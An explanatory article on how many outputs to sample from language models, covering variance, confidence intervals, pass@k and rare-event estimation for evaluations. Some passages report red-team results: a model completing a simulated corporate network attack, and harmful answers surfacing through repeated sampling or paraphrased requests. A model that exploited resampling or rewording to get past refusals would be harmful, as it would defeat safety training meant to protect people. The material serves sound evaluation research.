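# How Many Outputs to Sample from a Language Model: Sample Size, Precision and Cost in Evaluation and Interpretability

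## Sampled outputs, scores and the two kinds of random error

A language model generates text piece by piece and picks each piece partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Researchers may want to measure a model's benchmark score, the rate of some harmful output, or the effect of a change inside the model's reasoning. They estimate each of these from a finite sample of outputs. How many outputs they need, and for how many different prompts, depends on what they are estimating and how precise the estimate has to be.

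### From a prompt to a score

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a number z_j for every token j in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

q_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

A random draw from these probabilities gives the next token. The model appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The finished output is called a completion.

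T is the temperature, a setting that the user usually controls. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches 0, the model picks the most probable token every time, and in principle its output stops varying. At ordinary temperatures, small differences grow because each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one different word in the first line of a solution can lead to a different solution.

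A grader then turns the completion into a score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, submitted programs from 16 models to the official judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A program scored 1 if the judge accepted it, and everything else scored 0, including replies that contained no program. When scores are 0 or 1, each question i has a success rate p_i, the share of correct answers the model would give over an endless series of completions. A researcher who samples K completions can't observe p_i directly, only the share correct among those K. If a grader awards fractional scores, the expected score replaces the success rate.

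### What a score estimates

The estimand is the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation that the estimate would have across repetitions of the whole study. With a reasonably large number of questions, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors serves as a 95% confidence interval. Coverage is the share of repeated studies whose intervals contain the true value, and it is about 95% for a sound 95% interval. For example, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, so the interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

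These definitions don't specify what is repeated. If a repetition puts the same questions to the model again, the estimand is the model's mean score on those questions. If it draws new questions of the same kind, the estimand is the mean score over the population the questions came from. In *New Report*, released in February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the choice of questions, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

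Statisticians do not agree on when each estimand is the right one. Wang would reserve the fixed-question reading for unusual cases, such as a driving test with public questions or a particular open problem that somebody wants solved. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, also accepts it for scores on a published benchmark and for comparisons of two models on the same problems. The choice depends largely on the claim that the number has to support. "Model A solves more of these 500 problems than model B" is a claim about a fixed set, while "Model A is the better programmer" is about a population, and people who quote benchmark scores mostly want to make the second kind of claim. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* likewise notes that we almost never care about the particular items and report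 the number because we expect it to generalise.

### Whether the questions are a sample at all

The population reading assumes, as Miller (2024) does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, that the questions are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". Very few benchmarks were made that way. People write questions, or collect them from exams and websites, and keep the ones that seem suitable. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode. They concede that this is a census of one period rather than a random draw, and they call the population reading of their data an idealisation.

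The objection is older than language models. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, addressed it to social scientists who generalise from their data to some larger context. In the abstract of the 2012 edition, they call inference from convenience samples "a risky business" and add that statistical technique achieves little without a deep understanding of how the data arose. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, make a narrower objection. They accept that a benchmark's questions can be viewed as independent draws from some implicit distribution of tasks, but they don't extend this to the wording, because each question appears in a single phrasing and the same people or the same pipeline produced all the phrasings. A model that copes badly with that style may therefore lose marks throughout the benchmark.

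One reply is that readers will generalize to other questions even if the assumption is dropped, and an interval for the fixed questions doesn't support those claims. The population interval at least indicates how far the score might have moved if the benchmark had contained a different, equally good set of questions. It can reasonably be read as a minimum, because a biased choice of questions adds error that the interval doesn't include.

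A better reply, where possible, is to make the assumption true. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that evaluators choose which tasks to run and can draw them at random from a list. In one of the paper's tests, responses that a participant had rejected entered the sample at about twice the rate of the others, but the analysis treated the sample as random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the coverage of the nominal 95% intervals fell well below 95%. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) also treat benchmarking as inference about a real, finite population. The budget pays for only some of the questions in a large suite, and the interval applies to accuracy on the whole suite but not on questions outside it.

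So the assumption is good enough for planning a sample size, but it only weakly supports claims about tasks unlike the benchmark's.

### Question variance and completion variance

Suppose an evaluation draws n questions independently from the population and samples K completions for each. The question variance, V, is the variance of the success rates p_i across the population, and it exists because some questions are harder than others. The completion variance, S, is the population average of p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance of a single 0-or-1 score on question i. Miller calls V the variance of the conditional mean and S the mean conditional variance, while Wang uses the terms data noise and prediction noise.

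For any one question, the mean of K independent scores has expectation p_i and variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K. By the law of total variance, the variance of a question's mean score, over the draw of the question as well as the draw of the completions, is the variance of the expectation plus the expectation of the variance:

Var(question mean) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/K = V + S/K

The benchmark score is the average of n such means. Since they are independent, the variance of their average is one nth of the variance of each:

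Var = (V + S/K)/n

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Increasing n shrinks both parts of the variance, whereas increasing K shrinks only the part that contains S, so extra completions per question help little once S/K is much smaller than V. If the estimand is the mean score on exactly these questions, the V term drops out and the variance is S/(nK), with S averaged over those questions. Ye gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every run scores exactly 50%, so the score on this fixed set has no sampling error, yet V is 1/4, its largest possible value.

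The derivation requires completions to be independent given the question, and Zhou and colleagues note that caching or drift in a provider's system would violate this condition. It also requires the questions to be independent of each other. When questions share sources, intervals that ignore this can fail badly. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the coverage of such intervals fell from 0.99 to 0.54 as the questions became concentrated in fewer sources.

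A researcher can compute the standard error for the population mean without knowing V and S. Miller averages the K scores within each question, then divides the standard deviation of the n question means by √n. Estimating V and S separately requires at least two completions per question. Zhou and colleagues estimate S by averaging K/(K − 1) × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) over the questions, where p̂_i is the observed share of correct completions for question i. They then estimate V by subtracting the estimate of S/K from the variance of the p̂_i, because random variation among completions would otherwise be counted as differences in difficulty.

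Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove S. If true-or-false questions have success rates at T = 1 spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. At T = 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so each success rate becomes 0 or 1, S falls to zero and V triples to 1/4. The total variance with one completion per question is unchanged, but sampling more completions per question can no longer reduce it. The mean can also change. If the rates at T = 1 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 at T = 0. Wang found a similar trade-off when comparing pairs of real models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from the questions at temperature 0.2 and from the completions at 0.8, with about the same total.

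### A thousand completions, spent three ways

This example uses the evenly spread success rates and a budget of 1,000 completions. A uniform distribution on 0 to 1 has variance V = 1/12, and the average of p(1 − p) is S = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

| Questions × completions each | V/n | S/(nK) | Standard error, population mean | Standard error, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.0833 | 0.00017 | 28.9 points | 1.3 points |
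| 100 × 10 | 0.00083 | 0.00017 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.00008 | 0.00017 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

The values for the same questions are typical, and for a single question the true figure is between 0 and 1.6 points, depending on its success rate. A thousand completions of one question therefore give a precise estimate of that question's success rate but almost no information about the population mean. This imprecision would not be visible in the data, because one question can't show how much success rates vary between questions. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 halves the standard error for the population mean without requiring more completions, though it does require 900 more questions.

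### Two shortcuts that give the wrong error

The ten completions for a question share its difficulty, so an easy question that happens to get into the sample adds ten high scores at once. Pooling the 1,000 scores from 100 questions as if they were independent therefore understates the standard error. With an average near 50%, pooling gives √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, which is half the correct 3.2. A nominal 95% interval built on it would cover the population mean about 67% of the time. In general, pooling understates the variance by the factor 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ = V/(V + S) is the correlation between two scores on the same question. In the example, ρ is 1/3 and the factor is 4.

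Zhou and colleagues measured the error in the pooled interval's width on 99 LeetCode problems with five runs each. The interval was a median 2.05 times too narrow for new problems. It was 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set, because pooling counts differences in difficulty between problems as noise between runs. These factors come from one benchmark at temperature 0.3 and will differ elsewhere, but the direction of each error follows from the formula whenever questions differ in difficulty and K is greater than 1.

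Some evaluators instead run the whole benchmark a few times and report the standard deviation of the run averages. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on this noise alone. All the runs use the same questions, so the variance between them estimates S/n and excludes V. For example, if a model answers 100 true-or-false questions without randomness and gets 50 right, every rerun gives 50 again and the spread is zero. Across fresh sets of 100 questions, though, the count would vary with a standard deviation of 5, so a rival that scored 52 on the original set is not reliably better.

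Reruns give a poor estimate even of the completion variance. In an appendix, Wang simulates 10,000 tables of 100 questions by 5 completions, in which every score is a fair coin flip, and estimates S/n from each table in two ways. The first estimate is the variance of the five run averages. The second takes the variance of the five scores within each question, averages it over the 100 questions and divides by 100. Both are right on average, but the variance of the first is about 500 times larger. Its typical error is about 70% of the true value, against 3% for the second. A factor of about 100 comes from using all 100 questions separately. The rest is specific to fair coins, so other data would give a different ratio. Both estimates use the same 500 scores, and the second requires only that the evaluator keep each completion's score instead of the five averages.

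## How many completions one prompt needs

With a single prompt, there is no question variance. The quantity to estimate is p, how often the model shows some yes/no behaviour on that prompt, such as answering correctly or refusing. A completion that shows the behaviour is a hit, and n is now the number of completions.

### The formula for one rate

The observed share of hits, p̂, has variance p(1 − p)/n. With z = 1.96, the usual 95% interval, which relies on the normal distribution, therefore has the half-width

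h = z √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = z² p(1 − p)/h²

| True rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |
| 20% or 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 10% or 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 | 3,458 |
| 1% or 99% | 4 | 16 | 43 | 381 |

Because h is squared, halving the width of an interval requires four times as many completions, and going from ±10 points to ±1 takes about a hundred times as many. The formula also requires a value for p, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. The safe choice is 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. Unless the true rate is close to 0% or 100%, this adds few unnecessary completions. At 30% or 70%, for example, the formula gives only 16% fewer.

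The small numbers in the bottom row are misleading. At a true rate of 1%, four completions contain no hit 96% of the time, and a margin of 10 points is too wide to be useful. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin relative to the rate. If the half-width is to be a fraction r of p, the formula becomes n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p), which grows as p shrinks. A half-width of half the rate takes 16 completions at 50%, 139 at 10%, 1,522 at 1% and about 15,000 at 0.1%. So a rare behaviour needs fewer completions than a common one if the margin is fixed in percentage points, but many more if it is fixed as a fraction of the rate.

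### Where the normal approximation fails

If a model gives no hits in 20 completions, p̂ and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%. Yet a model with a true rate of 10% would produce this result 12% of the time. With one, two or three hits, the interval extends below zero.

At a true rate of 5%, 36% of samples of 20 completions contain no hits. Each of these samples yields a zero-width interval that misses the true rate, so the nominal 95% interval covers it only 64% of the time. A larger sample doesn't fix this if the true rate is lower still. With 100 completions, coverage is 63% at a true rate of 1%, compared with 94% at a true rate of 50%. Coverage depends on whether the sample is likely to contain a reasonable number of both hits and misses, which depends on the true rate as well as n.

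### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. For every candidate rate p, it asks whether p̂ is within z standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself implies, and it keeps all the candidates that pass. This leads to a quadratic equation with the solution

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

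The centre of the 95% Wilson interval is close to the share of hits after adding two hits and two misses to the data, which moves it towards 50%. With no hits, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or 16.1% for 20 completions.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed number of hits or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would have that probability. With no hits in 20 completions, the upper limit solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 16.8%. Coverage is at least 95% at every true rate and usually higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

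A Beta-posterior interval is a Bayesian interval that starts from a prior distribution for the rate. The prior is usually uniform, Beta(1, 1), though the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is also common. With the uniform prior, the posterior after x hits in n completions is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given the prior, the rate has a 95% probability of being in this interval. Many people wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

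| Hits | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0–0% | 0–16.1% | 0–16.8% | 0.1–16.1% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.6–58.4% | 10.8–60.3% | 6.7–65.2% | 10.9–61.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 29.6–90.4% | 31.3–83.2% | 26.2–87.8% | 30.8–83.3% |
| 50 of 100 | 40.2–59.8% | 40.4–59.6% | 39.8–60.2% | 40.4–59.6% |

The literature mostly favours the Wilson interval for general use. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that it combines good coverage with short length. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) also recommends it, and reserves Clopper-Pearson for cases where being conservative is essential. A safety claim that the rate of a harmful behaviour stays below some limit could well be such a case.

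The Wilson interval is less reliable when only one of its two limits matters. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) finds that its one-sided coverage is slightly too high at one end of the scale and clearly too low at the other. For example, one hit in 20 completions gives a lower Wilson limit of 0.9%. If the true rate is 0.5%, 9.5% of such samples contain at least one hit, so the lower limit exceeds the true rate almost four times as often as the nominal 2.5%. The lower Clopper-Pearson limit for one hit is 0.13%, which is below the true rate.

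Beta intervals suit researchers who have real prior information or want to carry the uncertainty into a further calculation, but they can fail completely at extreme rates. In the table, the interval for 0 of 20 starts at 0.12% and the intervals for higher counts start higher, so none of them contains a true rate of 0.1%. The usual fix is to start the interval at 0 when there are no hits.

### Simulated coverage, and the case for the normal approximation

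Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. Each simulated dataset has N questions with one answer each and a common success rate, which is mathematically the same as N completions of one prompt. For each N of 3, 10, 30 and 100, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 datasets per rate, for a total of 80,000. They computed intervals at 100 nominal confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the simulation five times with new random seeds.

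The normal interval fell well short of its nominal coverage at small N, and even at N = 100 the 95% interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which redraws the observed data with replacement and takes percentiles of the resulting averages, also did poorly. It fails when every answer is wrong, because every redrawn dataset is then all wrong too. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to nominal coverage at all four sample sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson interval covered the true value too often.

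Most of the shortfall comes from datasets that are all right or all wrong, which give a zero-width interval. When true rates are spread evenly, every count from 0 to N is equally likely, so these datasets make up 2/(N + 1) of the total, which is half at N = 3, 18% at N = 10 and 2% at N = 100. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives an average coverage of about 50% at N = 3 and 77% at N = 10. For 20 observations, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports coverage of 85.1% for the normal interval and 95.3% for the Wilson interval.

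The good result for the Beta interval is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. In more informative tests in an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from distributions concentrated near 50%, 83% or 17% while keeping the uniform prior. The Beta intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as N grew. Tests with the rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95% showed much the same pattern.

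For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They deliberately name no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, despite the "few hundred datapoints" in the paper's full title, because the threshold depends on the context.

For evaluations with many questions, Miller instead recommends the normal approximation. It holds for any score with finite variance, including fractional scores, and he considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Readers can also compute intervals and compare models themselves if a table gives each mean with its standard error. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands of examples. One of Miller's fictional models scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions, and the normal and Wilson intervals for that score differ by about a hundredth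 of a percentage point.

So the dispute concerns small samples and extreme rates, where the simulations and exact calculations support Bowyer and colleagues. For a yes/no score on one prompt, the Wilson interval takes one line of code and works as well as the normal formula at large n, so there is little reason to use anything simpler. The normal formula is still useful for planning if the sample will contain more than a handful each of hits and misses.

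### Three completed runs of ten, then six

Samples are often small when each completion is expensive. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

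The rate appears to have doubled, but the Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, so a direct test is better. In Fisher's exact test, if the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine completed runs fell at random among the twenty, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3, in either direction, would occur 37% of the time (p = 0.37). The exact test tends to give high p-values with samples this small, but the ordinary normal test, which has less of this tendency, still gives about 0.18.

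In a Bayesian comparison with independent uniform priors for the two rates, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate is about 90%. This sounds more favourable than the test result but is consistent with it. Given these counts, it is reasonable to expect an improvement, but its size is almost unknown, and it remains quite possible that the checkpoints are equal and the difference is due to chance.

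The counts show that both checkpoints can complete the simulation, though one success from each would have been enough to show this. They don't establish that the success rate doubled, or that it rose at all. They also don't show that the checkpoints are equally good, because ten runs each are usually too few to detect even a large difference. Choosing the number of runs needed to detect a difference requires a separate calculation. The intervals also apply only to this simulation. AISI points out that it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is easier than many real networks.

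AISI had other reasons to call the newer checkpoint's results stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. This is modest evidence of improvement, because if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten of ten attempts, the exact test for that simulation alone would give p = 0.21.

A more precise estimate would have required many more tokens. Estimating a rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points takes 93 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 93 attempts could use up to 9.3 billion tokens for one checkpoint on one simulation.

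### Graded and bounded scores

AISI also counted steps. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 on average, and a score of this kind distinguishes a run that stopped at step 30 from one that stopped at step 3. For the mean of a graded score, the standard deviation σ of single scores takes the place of √(p(1 − p)):

n = z² σ²/h²

If σ were 8 steps, estimating the mean to within 2 steps would take 62 runs. Ten runs would give about ±5 steps by the normal formula. Student's t-distribution accounts for the uncertainty in estimating σ from only ten scores, and its multiplier of 2.26 widens the interval to nearly ±6 steps. The t interval is exact if individual scores are normally distributed and approximate otherwise.

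If scores are bounded, the worst-case sample size can be calculated without estimating σ. For a score s between 0 and 1, s² is never larger than s, so the variance of scores with mean m is at most m − m², or m(1 − m). It reaches that maximum only when every score is 0 or 1. The table for yes/no behaviours therefore gives a safe upper figure for graded scores on the same scale, subject to the same warning about extreme means. Graded scores can need far fewer completions. With σ = 0.2, a half-width of 0.05 takes 62 completions, compared with 385 in the worst case.

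Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models mistakenly used the yes/no formula for all its standard errors, including those of fractional scores. The resulting intervals tend to be too wide because of the same inequality.

Researchers usually estimate σ from a pilot sample, but small pilots estimate it poorly. With ten normally distributed scores, the typical error in σ is about 24%, which makes n wrong by roughly half, so it is safer to plan with a larger σ than the pilot gave. A pilot is least reliable when most completions score about the same and a few score very differently, because it may include none of those few. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it doesn't use σ. It guarantees at least 95% coverage at any sample size, for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. It requires n = ln(2/0.05)/(2h²), or 738 completions for ±0.05, nearly twice the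 worst case under the normal approximation.

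## Rare outputs and success in k attempts

A margin of error of one percentage point is tight for a benchmark score but too wide to be useful for a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 completions. A model with that rate would show the behaviour about 100 times in a million queries, and a model with a rate of one in a million would show it about once, but an estimate of "0%, give or take 1 point" fits both. For rare behaviour, researchers usually want to check that the rate is below some limit or estimate it with a small relative error.

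### No hits in n completions

If the true rate is p, a sample of n independent completions contains no hits with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean sample rules out a rate with 95% confidence if that rate would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Putting a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 clean completions. Conversely, n clean completions give an upper limit of about 3/n. This limit is one-sided, and the upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

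The 3,000 completions are a minimum, because a single hit raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, and the same claim then needs about 4,700 completions. A model can also fail the test even if its true rate is below the claimed limit. Only 22% of samples of 2,995 completions contain no hits when the true rate is 1 in 2,000, and 74% contain none when it is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who expects a rate not far below the claimed limit should plan a larger sample that allows for a few hits, and fix its size in advance.

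A clean sample never shows that the rate is zero, because it is compatible with every rate from zero up to the limit. At any temperature above 0, the sampling formula gives every token a positive probability. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, any behaviour that text can express therefore has a rate above zero, though the rate may be far too small to matter.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, first taking one completion per request at temperature 0 and then 10,000 per request at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test and at least one harmful answer to 74% in the second. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may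 be mistakes by the grading model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

### Relative precision depends on the number of hits

Multiplying the sample size for a half-width of r times the rate, n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p), by p gives the expected number of hits:

np = z²(1 − p)/r² ≈ z²/r²

Estimating a low rate to within ±20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 hits (3.84/0.04), almost regardless of the rate. A margin of ±50% takes about 15 hits, and ±10% takes about 384. The count of a rare event has a standard deviation close to its square root. For a count of 96, the standard deviation is about 9.8, and 1.96 times 9.8 is 20% of 96.

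| Rate | Clean completions that put the rate below this | Completions to estimate it within ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 865 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95,944 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 960,304 |

Estimating a low rate this precisely thus takes about 32 times as many completions as showing that it is below a limit of the same size. A researcher who doesn't know the rate could keep sampling until they get a set number of hits, although that design needs a different estimator.

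Even very large samples can contain few hits. Angell and colleagues test a method that uses less compute by comparing it with estimates from 10,000 completions per request. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that many completions yield about ten hits. The Clopper-Pearson interval for ten hits runs from 0.048% to 0.18%, so the estimate used as the standard could be wrong by a factor of about two.

### Success in k attempts

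A user who can check answers, or an attacker who can try again, cares less about the rate p than about the chance of at least one hit in several attempts. This is pass@k. For one question and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a question on 1% of attempts, its pass@100 on that question is 63%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions and can't be calculated from the average success rate. Suppose a model never solves half the questions and solves the other half 20% of the time. Its average success rate is 10%, which would give a pass@10 of 65% if all the questions were equally hard. Its actual pass@10 is 45%, because repeated attempts never help with the first half.

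The standard estimator comes from Chen and colleagues, who published it in 2021 together with the HumanEval benchmark. If c of n completions are correct, it is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k completions that contain no correct one. As Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, describe it, the estimator averages over all subsets of size k. Each subset is a fair trial of k attempts, so the average is unbiased.

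With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, there are 252 groups of five completions, and 126 of them leave out the correct one, so the estimate is 0.50. Putting the observed rate of 1/10 into the definition instead gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. This plug-in estimate is too low on average, although it can be closer to the truth for a single set of ten completions, and here it would be exactly right if the true rate were 10%. At that true rate, pass@5 is 41%, but plug-in estimates from ten completions average 35%. This happens because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so sets with too many correct completions raise the estimate by less than sets with too few lower it.

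The estimator requires n to be at least k, since it chooses k completions from the n sampled. No unbiased estimator exists for n below k, because the expected value of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k.

When n equals k, there is only one group, so the estimate for a question is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derive its variance as (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ, which is the variance of a single yes/no trial that succeeds with probability pass@k. If the true success rate per attempt is 10%, the standard deviation of a pass@5 estimate for one question is 49 percentage points with 5 completions, 33 with 10 and 14 with 50. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but computing pass@k from exactly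 k attempts still gives the least precise estimate.

### Predicting pass@k from fewer than k attempts

Estimating pass@k for k larger than n requires a model of how success rates vary between questions. Many researchers have instead fitted a straight line to log-transformed pass@k at small k and extended it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues criticise this method because all the points on the curve for one question come from the same count of successes, so they aren't independent, and they also differ in variance. They add that the curve may not follow a power law at all, or may do so only at values of k beyond the data. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

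Their alternative treats the success rates as draws from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The number of successes on each question then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the researcher chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The prediction follows from

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. Questions that a model has not yet solved still contribute, because the fit uses the counts directly and doesn't treat an observed rate of 0 as a true rate of 0. Kazdan and colleagues also send each new attempt to the question with the fewest successes so far, since hard questions largely determine pass@k at large k.

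They tested this on recorded data from programming, mathematics and harmful-request benchmarks, using 10,000 attempts per question to compute the true values. In one comparison, each method received 10,000 attempts in total, less than 1% of the full data. The beta-binomial predictions for k between 10 and 1,000 were closest to the true values across models and datasets, while an earlier method of fitting a Beta distribution consistently underestimated success at large k. Most of the gain seems to come from the better fit. In a simulation with 64 questions and 256 attempts, the new fit reduced the mean squared error from 0.030 to 0.000017, and adaptive allocation then reduced it to 0.000006. That simulation drew the success rates from a uniform distribution, which is a Beta distribution, so the beta-binomial model's assumption held exactly.

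For real questions, the assumption that success rates follow a Beta distribution matters most for rates near zero. At large k, the unsolved share under a Beta distribution shrinks roughly as k to the power −α. Suppose two fits, with α = 0.2 and α = 0.3, agree that 40% of questions remain unsolved after 100 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, the first predicts that 16% remain unsolved and the second predicts 10%. A Beta distribution also gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so it implies that the model eventually solves every question. If some questions are impossible, the measured curve will level off below the predicted one. Researchers can check for this by fitting the distribution to a small part of their attempts and comparing its predictions of pass@k with the results from the rest. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below 1 in 10,000, and companies with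 millions of users would need predictions for much lower rates.

### Importance sampling

Direct sampling of n outputs can't distinguish between rates far below 1/n, because at any of those rates the sample will usually contain no examples of the behaviour. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing completions from a second model that shows the behaviour more often. Each completion that shows the behaviour gets a weight equal to the probability of that exact text under the target model divided by its probability under the second model. All other completions get a weight of 0, and the average of all the weights estimates the target model's rate.

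For example, if the target's rate is 1 in 10,000 and the second model's is 50%, an ideal second model would give every hit a weight of 0.0002. A sample of 500 would contain about 250 hits and estimate the rate with a standard error of 4.5% of its value. Direct sampling would need 5 million completions to reach the same precision. In practice the weights vary widely and the gain is much smaller. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer completions.

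The estimate is unbiased if the second model can produce every harmful text that the target can. That condition is easy to meet formally, but a finite sample also has to include the kinds of harmful text that the target is most likely to write. If the second model rarely writes them, most estimates will be too low, and occasionally a completion with a very large weight will push the estimate up. The estimate may be unreliable if a few weights make up most of the total, if it jumps as the sample grows, or if it changes with the choice of second model.

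Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling had found no hits, so their comparison doesn't cover the rates for which the method would be most useful. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check directly. Their version of the method also requires access to the target model's weights. Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, harmless-looking changes shifted the rate by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate was 0 for the original and 14% for the most harmful paraphrase.

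### Rare inputs and models of activations

The randomness can also come from the prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a random input makes a model rank a particular token highest, with no randomness in the output. Importance sampling over inputs fails when the inputs that trigger the token are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton therefore proposed fitting a distribution to the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, and calculating the probability of the token under that distribution.

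Their main method splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million artificial activations. The method can estimate probabilities below 1/n only because of this assumption. Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, for instance if both tend to be extreme on the same inputs.

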